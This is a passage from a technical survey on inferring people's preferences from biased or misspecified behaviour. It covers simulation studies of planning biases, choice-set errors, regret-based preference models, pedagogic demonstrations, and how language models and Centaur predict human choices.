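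This kind of misspecification is close to what Skalse and Abate's general theorem allows. They prove that a noisily rational model is ε-robust exactly when the agent behaves like a noisily rational agent whose reward function is within ε of the true one. But Villin and colleagues' result requires the same slightly different rewards to explain the agent's behavior in every environment, and a wrong discount factor usually violates that condition. For example, if an observer assumes a γ of 0.95 and the agent's γ is 0.90, the agent will seem to value a prize three steps away at 85% of its true worth and one ten steps away at 58%.

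## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

The theorems show only how wrong an inference can be. Measuring how wrong it usually is requires comparing the inferred preferences with the true ones, which nobody knows for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers who asked people what they want would have to assume which biases had affected the answers, and would never find out if they had assumed wrongly. People also have many biases at once, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of a single one.

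A simulated agent avoids both difficulties. The researchers write its reward function, choose its bias, record its behaviour and check what an observer infers.

### Building a bias into the planning equation

Chan and colleagues start with a rational agent, which works out the value of each situation by applying this update until the values stop changing:

V(s) = max Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

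The maximum is over actions and the sum is over next situations. They then alter one part of the equation at a time.

| Part altered | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noisy choice | Average the action values with weights exp(βQ), then choose by the Boltzmann formula |
| Transition function | Illusion of control | Replace T with Tⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Transition function | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply T by exp(ω(R + γV)), then rescale |
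| Reward | Distorted gains and losses | Replace a gain with ln(1 + R) and a loss with −c ln(1 + \|R\|) |
| Sum of present and future | Caring only about the most intense moment | Replace R + γV with the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ |
| Number of updates | Short planning horizon | Stop after h updates |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Replace R + γV with (R + V)/(1 + kV) |

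Each bias has a number that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, this number is n. If an action has an 80% chance of success, an agent with n = 2 treats the chance as 94%. An agent with n = 0.1 treats it as 53%, which is the reverse of an illusion of control.

The simulations tested these agents in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Each action could lead to either of two next situations. The agent earned a reward only when it left one of three particular situations. Each of the three rewards could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the environment and the agent's exact bias, and applied Bayes' rule to a record of 3, 15 or 30 actions.

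The measure of error was *log loss*, −ln of the probability that the observer finally gives to the true reward function. It is 0 if the observer is certain of the truth, 0.69 if the observer gives it 50%, and 4.61 if the observer gives it 1%. Giving 64 candidates equal probability results in a log loss of 4.16. Log loss has no upper limit, so an observer who is confident and wrong can have a much higher loss than one who gives every candidate equal probability.

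### How a bias can reveal more than rationality

Every bias Chan and colleagues tested, except the distorted view of gains and losses, had at least one strength at which the observer inferred preferences better than it did from a perfectly rational agent. They had expected the rational agent's preferences to be the easiest to infer. After 30 actions, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the altered transition function with n = 0.1 and noisy choice with β = 10. These comparisons use the best strength of each bias, chosen after the results were known. Many other strengths made inference worse, so the result shows only that a bias can help.

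A bias helps inference when it makes behaviour depend more on what the agent wants. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational agent always takes the second option, so an observer can't tell from its choices which of the three values is correct. A noisily rational agent with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who knows β can tell the three values apart after seeing enough choices. Chan and colleagues use a similar case to prove that noisy behaviour can determine the reward function completely even when rational behaviour contains no information about it.

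A systematic bias can also make an agent's behavior more informative about its preferences. In a 5-by-5 grid with slippery ice and holes, a rational agent took a detour to a reward worth 4 whether a nearer reward was worth 0 or 1. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward when it was worth 1, so an observer could infer that reward's value from the agent's path.

The last test was a driving simulation in which a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

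| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Reward from acting on the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing at random among the four weights gives a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the driver with a horizon of 7. That driver merged between the cars whatever its weight on speed. The drivers with shorter horizons also merged when the weight was low, but overtook by leaving the road when it was high. Their log losses suggest how many of the weights led to overtaking. If two did, the observer would always have to guess between two weights, for a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If only the highest did, the average log loss would be ¾ × ln 3 = 0.824.

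The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single set of weights for everything the driver cares about. In both columns, 1 is a perfect score. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, so it would probably do worse in practice. Even from that starting point, the weights it inferred for a horizon of 7 were far from the true ones. They still earned 86% of the possible reward, because the errors were mostly in the weights on things that made little difference to the merge.

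### When the observer assumes noisy rationality

Chan and colleagues then gave the same behaviour to an observer who always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In both the random environments and the driving task, this mistake harmed the inferences much more than any of the biases did when the observer knew about them. Some of the inferences were worse than the observer's beliefs before seeing the behaviour.

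In a small example of this, an agent repeatedly chooses between a near prize worth 1 and a distant prize worth either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it always takes the near prize. An observer assumes that the agent plans fully, with β = 2 and no discounting, so it treats every choice as evidence that the distant prize is worth 0.5. The errors in the table are the observer's, averaged over the two possible values. Regret is calculated on the assumption that a helper hands over whichever prize the observer thinks is better.

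| Choices observed | Log loss | Squared error in the distant prize's value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.07 | 1.13 | 0.50 |

An observer who knew that the agent ignored the distant prize would learn nothing and stay in the first row. The mistaken observer becomes more certain with every choice and is completely wrong half the time. Fitting β to the choices would not help, because the agent's choices never vary and the observer would conclude that it is extremely reliable.

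An approximate model of the bias is enough to avoid the worst errors. If the observer realises that the agent neglects the distant prize, but thinks it gives the prize a tenth of its proper weight when in fact the agent ignores it, the log loss after ten choices is only 0.72. Similarly, in many cases in Chan and colleagues' random environments, an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and a low γ, was also much less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But to learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one, the observer needs a precise model of the bias.

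### Why other studies find smaller errors

These losses seem to conflict with the experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which the error grew smoothly as the agent moved away from the observer's model. This is partly because the two groups studied different mistakes. Hong and colleagues started with a correct model and gradually increased the agent's bias, which is closer to misjudging the strength of a bias. Chan and colleagues' observer assumed the wrong type of bias, often a strong one.

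The choice of measure also matters. Hong and colleagues used the squared error of a single estimate, which is limited by the range of values the observer considers possible. In the example with two prizes, squared error and regret both double and then stop growing, while log loss rises without limit. Log loss is the better measure if someone will combine the inference with later evidence, because an observer who has almost ruled out the truth needs a lot of evidence to recover. Regret is more relevant for a helper who has to make one decision now, and it may be modest.

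Hong and colleagues' observer also had only one number to infer, and their bound assumes that correct data would identify it. In the example, the agent's behaviour contains no information about the distant prize, so any conclusion the observer draws about the prize comes entirely from the mistaken assumption.

### Learning the behavioural model from data

Instead of assuming a bias, which does so much harm when the assumption is wrong, an observer could try to learn the bias from examples. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether this works. They still needed assumptions, because every reward function fits every policy under some behavioural model. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, and also either that the observer knows what the agent wanted in some of those environments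 or that the agent is close to optimal.

In the version with known rewards, they trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into the agent's policy. They then froze the network, gave it new maps, and adjusted the rewards until its output matched the agent's behaviour on those maps. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

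The environments were 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Each method had 8,000 of the agent's policies to learn from, and in the first version 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The six kinds of agent were an optimal one, a naïve hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one with a short planning horizon, one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one that was underconfident about this. Each also had a noisy version. The score was the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

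| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts from optimality and adapts | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network that starts from nothing and adapts | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
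| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the bias improved the average by about 10 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But using a network instead of an exact planner lowered performance by about as much. For the optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while a network trained to imitate that agent recovered 87.3%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy cancelled out the benefit of learning, and recommend combining flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

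Measured by reward, the exact planner also did well on most of the biased agents without noise, although its model of how they planned was wrong. Most of these agents still headed for the best square, and a helper that knew where that square was could earn nearly the full reward.

The fifth method made neither of the extra assumptions. It recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour best, so anyone choosing between the methods by their predictions would have picked the worst one for inferring what the agent wanted. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because many squares had several equally good moves.

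Later work suggests that the learning method was the weak point. *Supervised Reward Inference* drops the behavioural model and trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. For every kind of agent on Shah and colleagues' grids, it matched or beat their network trained on known rewards and scored close to the maximum.

It also worked in simulations of a robot arm, where the behaviour could be misleading. In one test, the arm only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to its target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods did not move it any closer. In another test, the arm circled the mirror image of its target, and the method still found the target. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a goal can be inferred despite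 systematic mistakes, provided that different goals lead to different mistakes.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 known reward values each. In a version of the object-moving task where the arm circled a mirrored target, cutting the number of tasks to 80 lowered the score from 78% to 50%, and also cutting the reward values to 100 per task lowered it to 2%. The inferred reward function sometimes had false peaks in regions the data did not cover, and the trained policy then exploited them. A simulation can generate the known rewards automatically. Applying the method to people would require knowing what they wanted in thousands of cases, and researchers use simulations because they lack that knowledge.

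### Options the agent never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger bag. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

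How much harm this does depends on whether the agent considered the option that was best for it. Suppose a commuter prefers short journeys, with each 10 minutes saved worth 1 unit, and takes the shortest route they know. The observer initially thinks the commuter is equally likely to prefer short or long journeys, and assumes β = 1. The table shows the probability the observer gives to the commuter's true preference after seeing one choice. The last column gives the average regret that Freedman and colleagues measured for each type of mistake, compared with an observer who knew the right options.

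| Routes the commuter considered (minutes) | Routes the observer assumes | Belief with the right list | Belief with the assumed list | Average regret for this type of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60 | 50, 60, 70 | 73% | 88% | −0.04 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 50, 60 | 88% | 73% | 0.04 |
| 60, 70 | 50, 60, 70 | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 60, 70 | 50, 60 | 73% | 27% | 2.06 |

In the first two rows, the commuter takes the route that is best on both lists. Wrongly assuming that they also rejected a worse route strengthens the correct conclusion, and leaving out a worse route that they did reject weakens it. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if the agent would choose the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. The average regret was also close to zero (−0.001) when both lists included the best option but each had other options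 missing from the other list.

The mistake is more serious when the observer assumes the agent rejected a better option. In the last row, the commuter takes the longest route that the observer thinks was available, so the observer concludes the commuter prefers long journeys. In the third row, the 70-minute route is some evidence against that conclusion.

The regret figures come from four 20-by-20 grids in which an agent crossed lava to reach a goal, with 24 cases for each type of mistake. The median regret was zero for every type because most mistakes did not change what the observer would do. The average of 2.06 reflects a few cases with high regret, the highest being 24.7. In one case, the agent took the longest path on the observer's list, which also crossed the most lava, and the observer inferred that the agent preferred long paths and lava.

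Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer who is unsure should assume a long list of options, because that makes the worst type of mistake less likely. The advice is reasonable, but a long list also makes it more likely that the observer assumes the agent considered an option it never noticed. They drew most of their lists at random, but real oversights aren't random. In their one realistic example, the agent took "goal" to mean the end of the route. It therefore never considered a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, and this omission alone caused a regret of 0.67.

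### Beyond small artificial environments

In all these experiments, the observer's task was easier than real inference. The observer knew how the environment worked and, in the Bayesian experiments, had a short list of candidate reward functions that included the true one. Apart from added noise, the agents had one bias at a time, defined by a formula the researchers had written. The results show what would follow if people had these biases, but not which biases people have, how strong they are or how they combine. The sizes of the errors also depend on the environments, so a log loss measured in a random network of ten situations cannot be used to estimate how wrong an inference about a real driver would be.

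Researchers have tested many proposed methods only in simulation. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning rewards from people's preferences, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on anyone but themselves. However, simulated feedback is not always misleading. The same paper found only a small difference in performance between reward functions learned from simulated ratings and those learned from human ratings.

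Two recent projects use much larger simulations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* trains language models on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. The right answers are known, and simulated raters prefer the biased answer to the right one three times out of four. With every fixed β the researchers tried, training reduced the model's accuracy from 42.4% to about 1.7%. Since a fixed β only rescales the inferred rewards, no fixed value could reverse the raters' preference for the biased answers.

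The proposed method lowers β only for comparisons in which a second language model judges that the rater chose a biased answer. If the raters favour the biased answer by three to one, the right answer comes out ahead only if β for the biased choices is less than a third of β for the others. The method raised the share of right answers to 67.6%, or 53.5% when the raters favoured the biased answer by five to one. Its success depended on how often the second model detected the bias. The improvement over a fixed β was above 80 percentage points for the 21 biases detected more than 85% of the time, but at most 1 point for the four detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used some of the right answers to calibrate the judgements and to decide how far to lower β, so the method needs known rewards for some cases, as Shah and colleagues' method did.

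Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps someone construct a house in a version of Minecraft. The assistant has to infer the plan of the house from the builder's actions, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. To train it, they needed a simulated builder, so they compared eight behavioural models with recordings of five people following a blueprint.

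| Type of model | Error in predicting people's actions when building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (2 models) | 6.85 to 12.23 | 99% to 100% |
| Imitates the recordings (3 models) | 1.89 to 2.13 | 30% to 41% |
| Imitates and plans ahead (3 models) | 1.98 to 2.25 | 66% to 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model designed to approximate Boltzmann rationality had an error of 12.23. The imitating models predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, so most tests paired an assistant with a builder it had not trained with. The models that combined imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants. One of these assistants built about 26% of the house and reduced the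 simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179. It also reduced the number of actions that real people needed.

The assistant had trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so it had already learned roughly what people build. It would lack this advantage outside the game. Laidlaw and colleagues knew each builder's goal, even when the builder was a real person, because they had assigned it as a blueprint.

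## Studies of people's choices and judgements

Studies of real people need a substitute for the true preference, which is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, assigned blueprints. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used other people's judgements. It built a model that infers preferences while allowing for temptation and false beliefs, then checked whether the model's explanations matched those of people who saw the same behaviour.

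### Temptation and false beliefs

The behaviour consists of short walks on a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but it passes one of the donut shops and she goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids that shop.

The observer assumes that the agent's choices have Boltzmann noise. It also allows that the agent may discount hyperbolically, either naïvely or with foresight, and may be wrong about which places are open. It infers all of this together with the agent's preferences.

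An observer who assumes that Alice errs only through random noise cannot explain her walk well. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the first branch, which was nearer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Naïve hyperbolic discounting explains both choices. Suppose k = 1, with the donut shop three steps from the start and the café five. At the start, the discount weights are 1/4 for the donut and 1/6 for the café, so Alice heads for the café if she values it more than 1.5 times as much as a donut. At the shop door, the weights are 1 and 1/3, so she buys a donut if she values the café less than 3 times as much. Her walk therefore suggests that she moderately prefers the café.

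Beth may have foreseen the temptation and avoided it. But if the noodle shop on her route was closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The observer considers both explanations possible.

The choice of model matters most in a set of three walks, two of which end at the donut shop and one at the café. Under a model that leaves out time inconsistency, the agent prefers donuts and the café visit is noise. The model that Evans and colleagues built, which includes time inconsistency, gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café.

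Three experiments tested whether people reason like this. In the first, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had chosen the café before, then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without being given that background. False beliefs and simple preferences were now more common explanations than temptation, and the observer's top three explanations matched people's for both walks. Temptation ranks lower here because it explains the walks only for a narrow range of values, such as the ratios between 1.5 and 3 in Alice's case.

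In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever is chosen most often, since that rule would have led everyone to answer "donuts".

These experiments show that people consider biases when they explain behaviour, but they cannot show whether the explanations are right, because Alice and Beth are drawn characters with no real preferences to check the explanations against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard of comparison is a priority.

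### Comparing clips by reward or by regret

Researchers who ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour have to assume what people are comparing. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher *return*, meaning the sum of the rewards collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by the clip's regret:

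regret(clip) = Σ (max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))

The sum is over the steps in the clip, and each term is the value lost by taking action a instead of the best action. (This regret is different from the regret of a helper who acts on wrongly inferred preferences.) Both assumptions use the Bradley-Terry formula, one with returns and the other with regrets, where lower regret is better.

Suppose an agent is travelling to a destination and every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and the other shows two steps away. Both have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

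*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the observer assumes they judge by return. If the true reward is −1 for every step, whether towards a destination or away from it, the observer can explain every choice by a reward of 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away. The inferred function differs from the true one by potential shaping, with h(s) equal to the best long-run value available from s, so the best route is the same under both. But if the destination moves, the inferred function will still penalise steps away from the old one.

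Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify the best policies, while comparisons based on return may not be. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares returns without error ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Someone who compares regrets ranks the gamble above the safe option only when the prize is 11, even if the clip shows the gambler losing.

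Comparing clips by their returns can fail to identify the reward function, even when people choose noisily. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they compare. But it turns a reward of −1 per step into a reward of +1, and an agent that gains from every step will avoid reaching its destination.

Regret comparisons do not reveal the whole reward function either. Potential shaping leaves regret unchanged, so regret comparisons could not distinguish the walker who climbs for the view from one who likes climbing. Return comparisons could distinguish them. With β = 1, the first walker would prefer a clip of going home to a clip of the climb 88% of the time, because climbing in itself is worth −2.

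### What people did in the delivery game

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants the reward function of a game in which they steered a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. The instructions described these rewards as dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

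Given the true rewards, the regret model predicted the choices better than the return model, with an average log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. The typical probability assigned to the chosen clip was about 57% under the regret model, 54% under the return model and 50% under guessing, so most of the uncertainty remained even with the regret model.

Knox and colleagues then hid the rewards and inferred them from the comparisons. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the return model. Without that part, the return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

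The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action. Knox and colleagues made the best action hard to recognise from most positions in the game, so the model's success there is encouraging. The comparison still depends on participants having adopted the dollar values they were taught.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in similar games. They showed some participants each clip's return or regret, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

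The table compares each group with one that received no such help. "Rewards" means how often the inferred reward function led to near-optimal play.

| Change | People per group | Aimed at return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Better fit, better rewards | Better fit, better rewards |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Better fit, worse rewards | Better fit, better rewards |
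| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Better fit, better rewards | No better fit, better rewards |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly better fit, better rewards | No significant change in fit, better rewards |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the inferred rewards, but their results include an exception. People who learned to judge by return in the same game followed the assumed model more closely, yet the observer inferred worse rewards from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the limits of return comparisons. If people's answers lack information the observer needs, following the model more closely does not add it.

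Teaching regret in one game did not make people follow it more closely in another. The researchers suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the return model.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to random places, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers also considered a third rule, judging a clip by its rewards plus the prospects at its end, including the effects of luck. Under this rule, buying a lottery ticket that wins was a good choice, but under the regret rule it was still a mistake. A question meant to encourage the third rule instead moved people's choices significantly towards regret. With groups of about ten people, such effects are hard to predict from the wording alone.

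Influencing people's answers in this way is useful only if it does not change what they want. The researchers could check the results because they had taught participants the rewards. In an ordinary application, an observer could not easily tell whether training had clarified someone's preferences or replaced them with the trainer's rule.

### Demonstrating or teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether the robot should assume that people do this. They call a person who simply pursues the goal *literal*, and one who chooses actions that reveal it *pedagogic*.

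For example, suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on some grass, and initially considers both answers equally likely. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. A robot that sees someone on the pavement will put the probability that the grass is forbidden at 67% if it assumes the person is literal, and at 100% if it assumes the person is a teacher.

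The table gives the robot's average log loss in each case.

| | The person is teaching | The person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assumes teaching | 0 | Infinite |
| The robot assumes a literal person | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The loss is infinite when the robot mistakes a literal person for a teacher and that person happens to take the pavement although the grass is allowed, because the robot then rules out the truth. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person only makes the robot less confident than it should be.

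Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds whenever the person and robot share the same measure of success. A robot that assumes the person is teaching is by definition the best match for a teacher. With a robot that assumes literal behaviour, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because the teacher chooses actions to suit that robot. That robot is also the best match for a literal person. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than the opposite mistake.

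They tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. Half received points only for their own moves. The others were told that another person would learn by watching them, and that this person's points would be added to their own. The assigned reward function served as the true preference.

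As the theorem predicts, the robot inferred rewards less accurately when it mistook literal people for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal people. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot did slightly better if it assumed they were acting literally, although the difference was not significant. In simulations, where the teachers followed the formula exactly, the robot did better if it assumed they were teaching.

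One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. Simulating that mixture of people lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90% and hardly affected the other robot's. But the robot that assumed teaching would still have been more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

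The teaching model nevertheless predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model did. A model that mixed the two predicted them better still, but using it did not make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan construct a small example to show how this can happen. To put it in terms of drinks, suppose that three guests prefer tea and six prefer coffee, and a third of each group takes water. One model has these proportions right, while another is right about the tea lovers but wrongly assumes that two thirds of the coffee lovers take water. The first model predicts the drinks better, but an observer who uses it and starts out thinking both preferences equally common learns nothing when a guest takes water. With the second model, the same observer concludes that the guest has a 67% chance of preferring coffee, which is correct because two of the three guests who take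 water prefer coffee.

The second model succeeds because its error cancels the effect of the observer's mistaken belief that the two preferences are equally common. With the correct prior, the first model would also give 67%. The example shows that correcting one assumption can make the inference worse if another remains wrong, but it doesn't support using inaccurate models in general.

### Language models as observers

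Language models also have to infer people's preferences from their actions. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all of which are now several generations old.

The first test used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with those real choices. When GPT-4o was asked about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational behaviour, which was closer to what people had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier,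 and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

In the second test, the models compared 47 choices between sets of sweets, or of electric shocks, and judged which suggested a stronger preference for a particular item. For sweets, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and 0.95 with those of a rational observer. People's own rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational observer's. For shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people was lower, at 0.87.

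This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people expect others to choose more rationally than they actually do, and a model that matches people's inferences may share this mistake. The same problem affects Evans and colleagues' benchmark, although their participants did allow for temptation and ignorance, which the task with sweets gave people little reason to consider.

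Research on newer models has focused on how they make their own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes them as consistent, rational and unlike people in how they decide. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, while large advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found systematic differences between models and people in risky choices, and advises caution about using models to simulate people.

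A model's own choices are only indirect evidence of what it assumes about others. For example, an economist can maximise expected gains and still know that most people don't. So these studies don't show whether the models of 2025 and 2026 make the mistake that Liu and colleagues found.

### Predicting choices without inferring preferences

A language model can learn how people really choose if it trains on enough of their choices. Marcel Binz's research group built Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, which is otherwise critical, Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

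Centaur predicts what someone will do, so it estimates their policy. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even a perfect estimate would fit every reward function. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Centaur might correctly predict each time this person smokes, but it would make the same predictions for a contented smoker with the same habits.

An observer could combine Centaur's predictions of people's choices with a behavioural model, for instance by assuming Boltzmann rationality and inferring differences in value from the predicted probabilities. Better predictions would reduce the error from having too few observations, but they would not correct the behavioural model, so the observer would still mistake a common bias for a preference.

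Most of Centaur's critics question whether it explains the mind, which is separate from whether it reveals preferences. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs does not show whether a system thinks. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur never takes part in an experiment and only predicts how a story about a participant continues, which is the same task in all 160 cases. The paper accepts that Centaur may predict these continuations well.

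Other criticisms concern Centaur's predictions. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports that it recalled more digits than people do and responded faster than any human could. An observer who used Centaur in place of real participants would therefore overestimate how much people can compute.

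Another critique, by Ding and Liu, suggests that Centaur relies partly on memorised patterns. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best when given the full task description. They also did not address its successful predictions in situations it had not encountered. Those predictions matter most for inferring preferences, because an observer usually needs to know what someone would do after a change nobody has tried.

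## How to test which assumptions matter most

An observer can rarely check every assumption, so it helps to know which ones could change a decision. That depends on how the inference will be used. Someone who only wants to predict an agent's next choice in a familiar environment can tolerate errors that would mislead someone acting on the agent's behalf.

The observer can find the important assumptions in six steps:

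1. Write down the decision that the inferred preferences will serve, and the options available.
2. List the assumptions in the behavioural model. Give each a baseline value and a plausible range, using evidence other than the choices themselves.
3. Change one assumption and fit the reward function again, so that the altered model still explains the observed choices.
4. Record how much this changes the inferred rewards, the predicted behaviour in a new environment, and the regret from acting on the baseline inference.
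5. Do the same for the other assumptions, and then for pairs of them.
6. Collect data on the assumptions that could reverse the decision within their plausible ranges.

Refitting the rewards after changing an assumption shows how the inferred preferences depend on it. Keeping the old rewards would usually show only that the altered model fits badly. If there are many rewards, the STARC distance can summarise how much they have changed.

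### The two-prize example

In the corridor, the agent takes a prize worth 1 immediately 80% of the time, instead of waiting three steps for a prize worth L. The inferred value of the late prize is

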